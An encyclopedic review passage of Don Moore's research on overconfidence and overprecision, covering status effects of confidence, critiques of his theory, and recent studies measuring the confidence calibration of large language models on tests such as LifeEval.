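Unjustified confidence may still benefit people if it impresses others, and some of the best evidence comes from Moore's own research. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) found in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* that people who wrongly believed they were better than others gained higher status in their groups, both in brief encounters and over longer periods. They tended to speak first, sound authoritative and defer little to others. According to PsyPost's *Why are people overconfident so often?*, Cameron Anderson, Moore's colleague at Berkeley, thinks the desire for status is one reason overconfidence is so common.

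In those studies, however, the other group members were unlikely to discover how able anyone really was. In *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) gave people clear information about each person's performance, and the overconfident still had no less status than those who judged themselves accurately. In other experiments, though, witnesses who had been confident and wrong lost credibility, and job applicants who had exaggerated an important skill lost out to more modest ones.

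In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, including Moore and Anderson, suspected that the outcome depends on how people express their confidence. They asked 444 participants to choose one of two partners for a test of reading emotions in faces. The pair's average score would determine the participant's chance of winning $50.

Some participants read the two candidates' statements about a practice round. One candidate said he had beaten the vast majority of people, and the other said he had probably scored below average. The remaining participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked about their backgrounds without mentioning the test. One candidate stretched his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other hunched forward and spoke timidly.

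At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident candidate. The researchers then revealed that both candidates had scored below average in practice. Only 40% of the readers still chose the confident one, compared with 67% of the viewers. A repeat of the experiment with an age-guessing test gave similar results.

Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. People can check a boast against a score, but they can't tell whether a loud voice meant 60% or 95% certainty. In a later experiment, the researchers clearly tied a candidate's confident manner to his performance on the task, and his manner then counted against him when the results came out.

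The ratings in the first experiment suggest another reason. On a six-point scale, the two confident candidates both ended up at 2.8. The cautious candidate who had correctly said he probably scored below average kept his rating of 3.2, while the one who had only looked timid fell from 3.1 to 2.5. Much of the difference, then, came from participants rewarding a modest claim that proved accurate.

Well-calibrated people can therefore lose out to confident people who never say anything checkable. Moore advises anyone choosing a leader to ask for numerical claims that could turn out to be wrong. People who want status can adopt a confident manner without believing anything false. Moore's example is Jeff Bezos, who told early Amazon investors that they had about a 70% chance of losing their money. But the story of one successful founder is weak evidence, just like the stories of confident winners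 that Moore criticises.

### Reviews

*Library Journal* gave the book a starred review and called it "solidly researched", according to Westchester Libraries' *Perfectly Confident* catalogue page. The psychologists Krueger and Heck praise its scholarship and see it as a long-awaited answer to Shelley Taylor's *Positive Illusions* (1989), which promoted the benefits of flattering beliefs about oneself. Krueger was likely to be sympathetic, since he had co-written a 2003 review finding little evidence that high self-esteem causes success. The two reviewers would have liked a table of the techniques, which are scattered through the book.

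They also see a problem with the general advice to be moderate. A student who leaves an easy exam sure that she did well has probably underestimated her score, so becoming less confident would make her less accurate. She should instead raise her estimate of how everyone else did. She needs to know how hard the exam was before she can tell which way to correct her beliefs.

In James's crevasse example, Krueger and Heck think that someone who has no choice but to jump should stop thinking about how confident he feels, because it will only distract him. He should concentrate on his run-up and on which rocks to step on.

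## A new theory of overprecision and tests on language models, 2020 to 2026

People who are too sure of their judgments should often be surprised by the outcome, and that surprise should make them less sure next time. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) tested whether this happens.

### Surprise

In their first study, 446 people guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs. They said how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds of the truth, learned the true weight, and rated their surprise from 0 to 100. They were 66% confident on average but right only 36% of the time. The more confident they had been, the more surprised they were to be wrong and the less surprised they were to be right. But their average confidence was nearly the same for wrong guesses (65.7%) as for right ones (66.3%).

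The second study called for 115 people, who guessed ten more weights and the numbers on ten balls drawn from a bingo cage. They gave a 50% interval for each answer and also rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. The ratings predicted surprise much as before, but people who had given a narrow interval were no more surprised by a miss than people who had given a wide one.

Moore and Schatz suggest that people may find intervals hard to set. Alternatively, two reactions may cancel out. Someone who felt sure of the answer may be surprised when a narrow range misses it, and someone who thought a wide range covered almost everything may be surprised when that misses too. Moore and Schatz were also puzzled that people with wider ranges reported more confidence. But the rating question they quote asks how confident people were that the answer would fall within their range, and a wider range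 is a good reason to be more confident of that.

These intervals were too wide. They should have contained the answer 50% of the time, but contained it 66% of the time for bingo balls and 69% for weights.

People also learned from surprise inconsistently. In the second study, they widened their next interval after a miss, but how surprised they had been made no difference. In the third study, 151 people predicted coin flips and guessed weights, and surprise did reduce their confidence in the next round. Their average confidence fell from 60% in the first round to 53% in the twentieth. Some had predicted how surprised they would be if they were wrong, and they were more surprised than they had predicted.

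### Neglecting the ways to be wrong

In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, Moore (2022) offered the general theory his earlier work had lacked. According to this theory, people are overprecise because they neglect the ways they could be wrong, which are hard to consider in full when there are many. Someone asked for the year of Mozart's birth might remember that he was famous in the 1780s and settle on the 1750s. She could be confusing him with Haydn, misremembering how young he was when he became famous, or making a mistake that would never occur to her. Each possibility is a reason to widen her interval, but she can only allow for the ones she thinks of.

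Moore argues that this explains why the format of a question matters so much. People asked for an interval have to think of the alternatives themselves, whereas SPIES shows them the whole range of possible answers. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, and people can see it in the question.

The theory resembles an earlier one in *Known Unknowns* (2015), by Walters, Fernbach, Fox and Sloman. They argue that much overconfidence arises because people neglect missing evidence, whereas earlier researchers had blamed a biased reading of the evidence people have. Moore goes further by extending his theory to artificial agents. It should apply to any system that makes judgments from incomplete knowledge, because it doesn't depend on vanity or a desire for status.

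Two findings are hard to reconcile with the theory. If people are overprecise because they overlook alternatives, listing the alternatives should help, but in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* it usually made people more confident in their predictions. Moore could correctly reply that a list of possible answers is not a list of the ways one's reasoning might have failed, but that would weaken his explanation of why SPIES works. Neglecting ways to be wrong should also make people's intervals too narrow at any level of confidence, but the 50% intervals in his study with Schatz were too wide.

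### Knowing that one doesn't know

Moore returned to belief distributions in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2024), written with Jack Soll, Asa Palley and Joshua Klayman. The paper distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Commuting times in Philadelphia, for example, vary from person to person, and a forecaster also doesn't know exactly how they vary. Her distribution should therefore be wider than the true one, to allow for her mistakes about it.

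The researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality, to measure how tightly people bunch their probabilities. They ranked the bins from most to least probable and plotted the running total of probability against the share of bins counted so far. If J is the area under this curve and N is the number of bins, the coefficient is (2J − 1) × N/(N − 1). It is 0 when every bin has the same probability and 1 when a single bin has all of it.

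Their 2023 manuscript illustrates this with an imagined person guessing how long a random runner took to finish the 2016 Boston Marathon. Her coefficient is 0.395, while the true distribution's is 0.689, so her distribution is much flatter than the true one. Yet she gives a 38% chance to the bin she thinks most likely, five to six hours, which contained only 7.8% of the runners. She is overprecise even though her distribution, like those in *Wide of the mark*, is too flat.

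In the manuscript's first experiment, 594 people gave probabilities for commuting times, education, home prices, incomes and temperatures in randomly chosen American cities. Their average coefficient was 0.435, close to the true 0.404. Given how often they favoured the wrong bins, they needed a coefficient of 0.238 to be well calibrated. Their confidence was about ten percentage points too high on average. Telling some of them the median made them more accurate, but their distributions were no narrower than those of people who had to guess it. In the second experiment, the researchers either told people the most common category for some cities and then stopped, or began telling them halfway through. Neither procedure changed how widely people spread their probabilities.

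The third experiment separated the two kinds of uncertainty more directly. One group estimated the share of people in a city's most common category, whichever category that was. Another group chose the category they thought most common, then gave the chance that a random person belonged to it. Anyone who might have chosen the wrong category should give a lower answer to the second question.

| Question | Average answer | Truth |
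|---|---|---|
| Share in the most common category | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of being in the category they chose | 41.0% | 28.0% |

People had a good idea of how much the world varies, but made almost no allowance for having chosen the wrong category. They were aware of the risk, since those who said they were less sure of their choice gave lower chances. But those who were very sure gave higher chances than people gave for the most common category, which no amount of confidence in the choice can justify, and the two effects cancelled out.

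This changes what "neglect" can mean in Moore's theory. At least in these experiments, people knew they might be wrong but did not know how to express that doubt as a number. If so, reminding them that they are fallible will help little, and they need a procedure for widening their estimates.

### Informative answers and rational mistakes

*The case for overconfidence is overstated* proposes a rival account, that people give narrow intervals because they want to be informative. To test whether this could explain the size of people's errors, Dorst and Mandelkern simulated people with perfectly calibrated beliefs who gave up some accuracy to be more informative. Even a modest preference for informative answers made the simulated people's 90% intervals far too narrow.

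Moore's 50% intervals fit this account better than they fit his own. If people give the same everyday range at every level of confidence, that range could easily be too narrow for 90% and too wide for 50%. In a comment under the essay, Dorst says Moore told him about unpublished findings in which 20% intervals were too wide.

The wish to be informative explains why intervals produce especially large errors, but not why errors remain without them. In their third experiment, Soll and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and didn't ask for intervals, but the answers were still 13 points too high.

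Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, makes a more general objection in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), which is that being miscalibrated is different from being irrational. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, but lands heads only 30 times in 100 tosses. Anyone who was 60% confident of heads on each toss is badly miscalibrated, but only because of bad luck. Someone who learned geography from an outdated textbook may also have good reasons for beliefs that are wrong.

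He applies this to the hard-easy effect by imagining a woman who knows each coin's exact bias. She guesses how a set of coins will land, and each guess has a 50% to 100% chance of being right. Over many sets she is perfectly calibrated. But in the sets where only 60% of her guesses are right, her average confidence is 72.7%, and in those where 90% are right, it is 77%. A low score is partly due to bad luck she couldn't have foreseen. Sorting tests by their results will therefore make even a perfectly rational person look overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones.

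Real people showed a larger effect. Dorst asked 200 Americans which of two big cities had more people. On the hard questions, their confidence averaged 75.1%, but they got 45.2% right. On the easy ones, their confidence averaged 84.7%, and they got 92.1% right. He could match these results by assuming either that people's confidence varies randomly around the rational level or that their evidence about cities is sometimes misleading. He chose the second assumption only after seeing the data, and warns readers to treat it with caution.

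The argument also applies to intervals. Giving a 90% interval usually amounts to being 95% sure that the truth is above the lower end and 95% sure that it is below the upper end. Suppose that on a hard test only 75% of such beliefs are true. Each end is then wrong 25% of the time, and since the truth cannot be both below the lower end and above the upper end, the interval misses half the time. Researchers find about the same miss rate.

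Moore's evidence answers part of this. Soll and colleagues picked their cities at random rather than selecting questions that people tend to get wrong, and overprecision appeared in every domain. Dorst could still say that what Americans have heard about one another's incomes and commutes is misleading. The comparison between the two questions in the third experiment is harder to explain this way, because a rational person's two answers should be consistent even if her evidence is misleading. This comparison tests rationality in a way that hit rates alone cannot, though it is not conclusive because different people answered the two questions.

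### Eleven language models

If overprecision comes from incomplete knowledge rather than human vanity, artificial systems should show it too. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, including Moore, tested this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 11 large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. The models had to state the probability that each answer was correct.

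On average, the language models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. But on the easy science and reading tests, nearly all of them were underconfident. OpenAI's o3, for example, got 97.7% of the reading questions right, but its average confidence was 75.6%.

The same test could be hard for one model and easy for another. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o was 85.6% confident and got 36.1% right, while o3 was 81.5% confident and got 96.5% right. DeepSeek-R1 also scored high, with 95.3% right, but it was still overconfident at 99.7%. The overall gap of nine points therefore depends partly on how many hard questions the researchers included.

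All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so these percentages do not apply to the systems people use now. A stronger model might look less overconfident on the same tests only because the tests are easier for it.

### LifeEval

The team wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. In a typical question, a model must guess the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and give the probability that its guess is within five years of the truth. For example, a model might guess 78 and give a probability of 35%. Its guess is right if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83.

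The researchers can work out the true probability from the US government's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age for people who have reached it. For each age i in the range, they multiply the chance that the man reaches that age, S, by the chance q that he then dies before his next birthday:

P = S₇₃q₇₃ + S₇₄q₇₄ + … + S₈₃q₈₃

To find S₇₃, they multiply the chances of surviving each year from age 25 to 72. In an invented example, 70% of such men reach 73 and 3.5% of those die within the year, so the first term is 2.45%. If all eleven terms add up to 32%, the model was overconfident by three points.

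The score is a probability, so luck doesn't affect it. The researchers also set the difficulty in advance by asking for a guess within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Dorst attributes the hard-easy effect to sorting tests by their results, which mixes difficulty with bad luck, so that explanation cannot apply here.

The effect appeared anyway. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

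Five of the models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models. The two groups' guesses were about equally accurate, but the reasoning models' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
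| Correlation between confidence and actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Added overconfidence when the best possible score falls by 10 points | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. It found almost none in the answers from Anthropic's two reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but these models were also close to calibrated on average, so memorization does not fully explain the reasoning models' calibration.

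Michael and colleagues compare the reasoning models' advantage to how people become less overconfident when they consider what information they lack. The advantage did not extend to every task. In one test, the researchers gave the models answers to rate and said the models had written them earlier, although about half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 was 95.7% confident on average, but 52.1% of the answers were correct.

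### Noise or neglect?

Moore's 2022 theory does not predict underconfidence. Neglecting ways to be wrong can make an agent too confident, and this overconfidence may disappear when there are few ways to be wrong, but it should not turn into underconfidence. Michael and colleagues explain the shift from overconfidence to underconfidence more simply. They treat confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, which therefore changes too little when a task becomes harder or easier. In LifeEval, the actual probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest questions while the models' confidence rose by only 46, leaving them overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest.

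The researchers do not think noise explains everything, and add that models, like people, may lack relevant knowledge without being aware of it. On LifeEval, the reasoning models were not overconfident overall, so a weak response to difficulty is enough to describe their errors. The chat models were nearly 14 points too confident on average, which needs further explanation. Neglect of missing knowledge could explain it, but so could training. Developers adjust models according to human ratings, and if raters prefer assured answers, models may learn to give them. Models also learn from human writing, so they may have picked up a bias they share with people from that writing, and the bias need not be a property of all thinking systems.

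The underconfidence does not refute the 2022 theory either. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a single answer mixes overprecision with overestimation. Moore and Healy had already found that people underestimate themselves on easy tasks while remaining overprecise.

Intervals avoid this problem, but models handle them badly. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini numerical questions on finance, medicine and general knowledge, and requested intervals that the models should be 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% sure contained the answer. The width of the intervals did not correlate with the confidence level requested. People asked for intervals behave in much the same way, and for both people and models it is unclear whether they were too sure of their answers or did not follow the question.

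Moore's next study uses whole distributions instead. Moore (2026) described the design of *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* in April on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of a study's results. The entry gives no results. People and models will report a belief distribution, and Moore will calculate its mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the possible values from the centre, weighted by their probabilities. If someone gives a 50% chance to 10 and 25% each to 9 and 11, the deviation is 0.5. If the true distribution gives 50% to 10 and 25% each to 8 and 12, its deviation is 1, so this person is overprecise.

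This measure lets researchers compare people and models directly, but it could miss the kind of overprecision that Soll and colleagues found. The imagined marathon forecaster spread her probabilities more evenly than the true distribution and was still far too sure of the answer she thought most likely. A person or model whose distribution is as wide as the true one but centred in the wrong place would pass Moore's test and still be overprecise.
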